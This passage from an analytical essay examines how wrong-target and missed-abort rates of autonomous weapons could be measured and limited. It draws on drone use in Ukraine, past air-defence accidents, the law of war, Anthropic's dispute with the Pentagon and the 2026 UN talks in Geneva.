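Many drones in the war in Ukraine can now fly the last part of an attack by themselves. Typically a pilot picks the target on video and locks the drone onto it, and the drone can then continue even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

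An increase of that size explains why both armies want the technology, but it is an increase in hits, reported without a count of wrong targets or of attacks that the drone or its pilot broke off. The gain also comes with a weaker override, because operators cannot stop an attack when the link is down. In the earlier worked example, operators would stop 18% of wrong attacks instead of 55% if the link worked 30% of the time instead of 90%. Without autonomy, most drones that lost their link would have missed, and some of those misses would have prevented hits on wrong targets.

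In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion column, relays New York Times reporting that people had programmed the drone to fly to the area and that its onboard AI reportedly chose the object to attack, which goes further than final guidance. The claim rests on Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage, where they found a computer chip suited to image recognition.

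The column is a second-hand account and cannot establish how the drone selected its target. Investigators could learn from the chip what the drone was capable of computing, but they would need the stored software, and ideally a flight log, to determine what it computed during the strike. More importantly, the column does not establish whether the strike was an error. If the people who launched the drone wanted it to hit petrol stations, then the detector worked and the abort logic had no reason to stop the attack. In that case, the deaths are a matter for a war-crimes inquiry and should not be counted as missed aborts. Usually only the attacking side knows what its commanders intended.

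Neither army appears to have published figures on wrong targets or aborted attacks for its autonomous munitions. Both have obvious reasons for silence.

### Why incident records give no rates

A single well-investigated accident can prove that a failure mechanism exists. The Tornado accident showed that a missing IFF reply and a crew's approval were not two independent checks, and the F/A-18 accident showed that putting launchers on standby does not necessarily make an automatic weapon safe. Developers who treat their safeguards as independent have to explain why such shared causes cannot occur in their own weapon, and these investigations are the best available list of causes to check for.

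It is impossible to estimate a missed-abort rate from accident inquiries, because they leave out the cases in which a crew correctly held fire. Suppose that, besides the two false tracks they fired on, Patriot crews in 2003 recognised two others in time. They would have missed two of four necessary aborts, a rate of 50%. If they had recognised 198 others, the rate would have been 1%. Both rates are consistent with the public reports.

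Near misses are also easily left out of official accounts. The first official statement on the Gettysburg incident mentioned only one aircraft. Almost a year later, the investigation added a second jet, which a missile had narrowly missed, and a third, which the cruiser had targeted but did not fire on, raising the count of mistaken engagements from one to three. Whether the third counts as a successful abort depends on why the crew did not fire. All three engagements shared the same causes, so statistically they are closer to one trial than to three.

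Some of the missing data probably exists. Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes engagement because Aegis had recorded its sensor data. The same kind of recording from uneventful days would show how often a system labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile and how often the crew caught the error. Navies and armies would have to keep those recordings and pay analysts to review them.

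## How low the error rate must be

Even if armies kept and analysed those recordings, someone would still have to decide which error rate to accept. American policy calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but gives no figure. The law of war is a natural place to look for a figure because it contains an explicit duty to abort.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack in two cases. The first is when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, such as a tractor mistaken for a tank, or that it has special protection, as a hospital does. The second is when it becomes apparent that the attack may cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, which can be the case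 when a family is sheltering behind a real tank.

The words "becomes apparent" make this duty narrower than an abort demand. If the tracker switches from a tank to a tractor without reporting that it has lost the target, and nobody is watching the video, the mistake does not become apparent to anyone before impact. The munition has missed an abort, but perhaps nobody has breached the duty to cancel. Taken alone, this duty would favour armies that watch less. But Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing weapons and methods. An army that could have kept an operator on the video link would therefore have to explain why it did not.

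The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), confirms that the duties fall on people. Abort logic is therefore a precaution that people take in advance. Britain's delegation described the link similarly in the group's final week of talks, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. People make the judgements that Article 57 requires about expected harm and advantage, then apply them through controls on the weapon and on how troops use it. The missed-abort rate measures how well one of those controls works.

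Article 57 uses the terms "feasible" and "excessive" without attaching percentages to them, so it sets no maximum error rate. Singapore's delegation pointed out that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Other articles require attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is in civilian use. A detector score of 0.9 leaves some doubt, as does almost every identification in war, and the treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions.

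The duty to choose weapons carefully at least provides a way to rank them by error rate. If two munitions would destroy the tank equally well, but one misses 2% of its abort demands and the other misses 10%, a commander who has both has a strong legal reason to use the first. If only the second is available, the duty doesn't specify an error rate at which the commander must call off the attack.

### What a weapon review decides

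Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a method or a pass mark, and states need not publish the result. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Reviewers ask, among other things, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target. Courts have occasionally used measurements to answer that question. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the Orkan, an unguided rocket that could miss by about a kilometre at its maximum range, was incapable of hitting specific targets when Milan Martić's forces fired it at Zagreb. The judges were assessing one attack on one city and did not set a one-kilometre limit for other weapons.

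A legal review will often find an autonomous munition lawful only in some places. One that mistakes one tractor in a hundred for a tank might be lawful over empty desert but unlawful over farmland at harvest time. A review is therefore most useful if it lists the conditions in which the munition may be used, and reviewers can do this only if testers give them an error rate for each condition. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual from the research institute UNIDIR with realistic scenarios and legal questions for each. Testers could turn such scenarios into staged tests in which the munition has to abort.

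The UN draft calls for a new review of any modification that has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This is a better trigger than the addition of new operating states, because retraining a detector may change targeting without adding any. However, the draft does not define "significant".

### Errors per strike, per hour and per non-target

Any limit on the error rate needs a denominator, such as hours flown, non-targets passed or strikes carried out. For example, a munition that can land and fly again might fly over farmland for 10,000 hours, pass 500,000 objects that are not targets, and carry out 200 strikes, 20 of them on the wrong object. An army might then move it to the edge of a town, where it meets twenty times as many non-targets per hour but the same number of tanks.

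| Measure | Farmland | Edge of town |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targets met per flight hour | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong strikes in 10,000 flight hours | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong strikes per non-target met | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Wrong strikes per flight hour | 1 in 500 | 1 in 25 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 69% |

The maker could truthfully advertise one error in 25,000, and a critic could truthfully object that the same munition, unchanged, hits the wrong target in most of its strikes near the town.

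Flight hours work well for measuring crash rates, but wrong strikes per flight hour is a poor measure because an army can lower it by flying over empty country. The share of strikes that are wrong is closest to the standard in Article 57, which applies to each attack. But that share also depends on how many real targets are present, so a trial against an armoured column will make the weapon look more accurate than it would be where targets are scarce.

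The rate per non-target is the easiest to apply in a new place, provided that the objects there are no easier to mistake for targets. But it always sounds tiny, so a useful limit would pair it with the number of non-targets the weapon will meet. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong strikes expected in the area. None of the three measures tests the safeguards separately, so testers still need the rate per abort demand.

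### Matching trained people

Perhaps the most intuitive standard is that an autonomous weapon should do at least as well as trained people in the same conditions. The best argument for it is that it could save lives. If crews wrongly strike three in every 1,000 civilian vehicles they meet and a munition strikes two, an army that insists on crews hits one more vehicle per thousand. Russia's delegation told states preparing the treaty's review conference that these weapons could considerably reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript. The delegation gave no figures for either people or machines.

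Few such figures exist, because accident inquiries leave out correct decisions and the Maven team had no human baseline. Staged trials could provide one, but they would have to be large. If crews miss 10 of 100 abort demands and the munition misses 7 of 100, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so the munition could easily be worse. If the true miss rates were 10% and 7%, testers would need a little over 1,000 abort demands each for the crews and the munition to have an 80% chance of showing that the munition is better.

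The philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that the comparison makes sense in this form. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the task and the user. A rifle's chance of jamming, for example, is higher in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and lower if a marine clears the sand from it. On this view, an army should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, since technicians, planners and armourers affect the result in both cases.

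If the error rate depends on terrain, weather and crew, a single score is inadequate and more measurement is needed, because testers have to estimate the rate for each combination that matters. Operator skill also helps only up to a point. A marine can clear a jammed rifle between shots, but even the best operator can do nothing for a munition that has lost its link during a dive.

Wood also separates unreliability from predictable misbehaviour. An anti-radiation missile that homes in on a civilian transmitter is doing what its designers intended, and he blames the people who launched it in the wrong place. The distinction matters when a court assigns responsibility, but it should make no difference to an error bound, since the people beside the transmitter suffer an unintended engagement in either case.

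Even a fair comparison of averages can hide a group that does much worse. In this invented example, the munition has the better average.

| Civilian vehicles met | Wrongly struck by crews | Wrongly struck by the munition |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 cars | 27 | 9 |
| 1,000 tractors | 3 | 15 |
| All 10,000 | 30 | 24 |

The munition makes a fifth fewer mistakes but is five times as dangerous to anyone on a tractor. Farmers could reasonably object to facing more risk so that other people face less. The UN draft asks states to reduce unintended bias, including in data sets, but an army can find this bias only if it counts errors by group, which takes more testing. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3% for each of ten kinds of vehicle, testers need about 1,000 error-free encounters with each kind, or 10,000 in all.

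Averages also don't show how errors cluster in time. A thousand munitions with the same software may all make the same mistake on the first morning of the harvest, whereas a thousand gunners would make different mistakes on different days. Even if the yearly totals were equal, the commander would need a way to ground the whole fleet of munitions within hours.

### A limit for each use

Another approach is to set the limit according to where the weapon will fly and what an error would do, and to let a commander accept the remaining risk. Test ranges already do something similar when they set a reliability target for flight termination and ask the vehicle's owner to accept the risk of a needless termination. A commander knows details that a general standard can't cover, such as how much the target matters, who lives nearby and which other weapons are available. Canada's delegation similarly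 argued in the UN talks that measures for human control should depend on the circumstances.

An example shows how much the limits would vary. Suppose a commander will accept a one-in-ten chance of a wrong strike during 100 flight hours.

| Area | Non-targets met | Highest acceptable rate per non-target | Error-free encounters needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 20 | 1 in 200 | About 600 |
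| Farmland | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | About 150,000 |
| Edge of town | 100,000 | 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The munition with one error per 25,000 non-targets would meet the limit at sea, if it is as accurate with ships as with tractors, but not the limit over farmland. Testers could realistically show that a weapon meets the limit at sea, but no live trial could show that it meets the limit for the town. Restricting the weapon to emptier places therefore also makes the claim about its errors easier to check.

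The commander who accepts the risk does not bear it. A commander may also accept a 10% chance of a wrong strike each day for ten days, which means a 65% chance of at least one wrong strike over the period. The scheme would be safer if someone outside the operation set the limit for a whole campaign beforehand, and the commander could only tighten it.

False aborts complicate the choice because some of them lead to deaths. In a hypothetical example, a ship's defence system faces 100 real missiles and 10 friendly aircraft wrongly labelled as missiles. At a bold setting, it shoots down three of the aircraft and lets one missile through. At a cautious setting, it shoots down one aircraft and lets eight missiles through. If each aircraft carries two people and each missile that gets through kills five, 11 people die at the bold setting and 42 at the cautious one. If the aircraft are airliners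 carrying 150 people each, the figures are 455 and 190. The better setting therefore depends on which aircraft are present. A false abort by a munition hunting tanks usually does much less harm, although the surviving tank may kill someone later.

### A person's judgement of every attack

Some states and campaigners would not accept an autonomous attack at any error rate. Austria's delegation said humans must always remain in control of these weapons, and Panama's argued that human control is also necessary to establish who is legally responsible if an attack turns out to be a war crime. In its statement to the talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

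Even an error rate of one in a million will not satisfy someone who holds that killing requires a person who can be asked for reasons afterwards and punished for bad ones. A detection rate also measures only how well the software sorts tanks from tractors. It can't show whether destroying a particular tank is worth the danger to the family behind it, because no data set contains agreed correct answers to that question.

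It is less clear what the position requires in practice. An operator who approves each strike on live video is judging an attack. It is debatable whether the same is true of a commander who launches a munition to attack any tank it finds in the next hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, told the talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. If they exercise this control before launch, they have to predict what the munition will do, and for that they need its error rates.

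Singapore's delegation objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that incoming missiles leave a defender only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This objection is strong for ships under attack but much weaker for a munition that can circle for an hour while someone examines the image.

Human judgement can also fail in the same conditions as the machine, as it did when a Patriot crew and its computer both relied on the Tornado's missing reply. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that weighs human control against human certification, points out that designers must know the limits of both people and machines before dividing the work between them, and that those limits are often unclear. A rule that requires human judgement should therefore come with a measured success rate for the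 people who exercise it and a default for when they cannot see. For an attack on a tank, the default should be not to strike, as it already is in an approval design.

### Waiting until someone shows it works

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He added that the necessary guardrails do not exist and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

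Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the models for "any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that its officials, unlike a supplier, answer to elected leaders and have their own testing rules. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But neither Article 57 nor Article 36 sets a number for how reliable a weapon must be, so the phrase "any lawful purpose" mainly determines who chooses that number.

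The argument for waiting is that a new weapon should stay in approval mode until someone has shown that it rarely fails to abort when it should. It has no record, and a few dozen flights cannot show a low missed-abort rate. The people who would be harmed by a wrong guess have not agreed to the risk. The maker of a model may also know its weaknesses better than the customer does.

Amodei did not say how much more. The statement contains no error rate, test conditions or threshold, so readers cannot tell which future result would justify a different answer, or whether any of the stronger models AI companies have released since February would pass. The claim also concerns general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a boundary check, or on a small network trained only to find tanks, which needs its own tests.

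Waiting can harm more civilians if the alternative is an artillery barrage. An army can reduce that harm by letting the software run without authority to attack while an operator makes the real decisions. The munition would record what it would have attacked, and analysts could compare its choices with the operator's. Every object that the software would have struck and the operator rejected would show, at no risk to anyone, what sort of mistake the later safeguards would have to catch. The operators' own errors would make the record less accurate, so independent analysts would have to check a sample.

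The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals judges accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, which is a separate question from whether the models are reliable.

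### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The experts' group adopted elements for a possible agreement on 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the elements include a requirement of control and human judgement and measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime.

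Under the December 2025 draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition that destroys itself after an hour could satisfy the clause even if nobody could stop it before then. The draft does not define "timely" in seconds, although for the hypothetical munition the difference between two and three seconds before impact determines whether an abort can work. The draft also calls for tests with realistic simulations, training, understandable controls, measures against automation bias, and investigation of incidents that may have broken the law.

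Another clause would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A later version dropped the limit on engagements, and the ICRC and several states asked for it back. Whether or not they had this reason in mind, that limit is statistically valuable because it is the only one in the draft that gives a guarantee without any test data. If a weapon can carry out at most five strikes per flight, it cannot make more than five wrong ones, however badly testers have misjudged its error rate.

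The ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse becomes a military objective when soldiers fire from it and usually stops being one when they leave, so it may no longer be one when the munition arrives. People's status also changes when they surrender or are wounded. Both proposals would remove cases where the weapon must abort but its camera can easily miss the reason.

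It is less clear whether the provisions on reliability survived the talks. According to Human Rights Watch, the draft under discussion on 1 September contained provisions to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Two days later, the United Nations transcript shows, Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias in a revised text. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The chair did not mention reliability by name when he presented the result.

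None of these drafts contained an error rate. The ICRC told the group that the control measures set no specific thresholds, not even a maximum area or time, and that their details will vary from case to case. The ICRC treated the measures as a minimum that every state must meet, but Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye insisted that the elements create no new legal duties and do not require constant direct control.

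The review conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

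Any single government can still block an accord in 2028, so a common numerical limit is very unlikely. A requirement that each state set its own limit before using a weapon, and record the error rate's denominator, might stand a better chance. Governments that want more could negotiate a separate treaty without the consensus rule, but it would not bind the main makers of these weapons unless they joined. Russia's delegation has already called work in other forums counterproductive.
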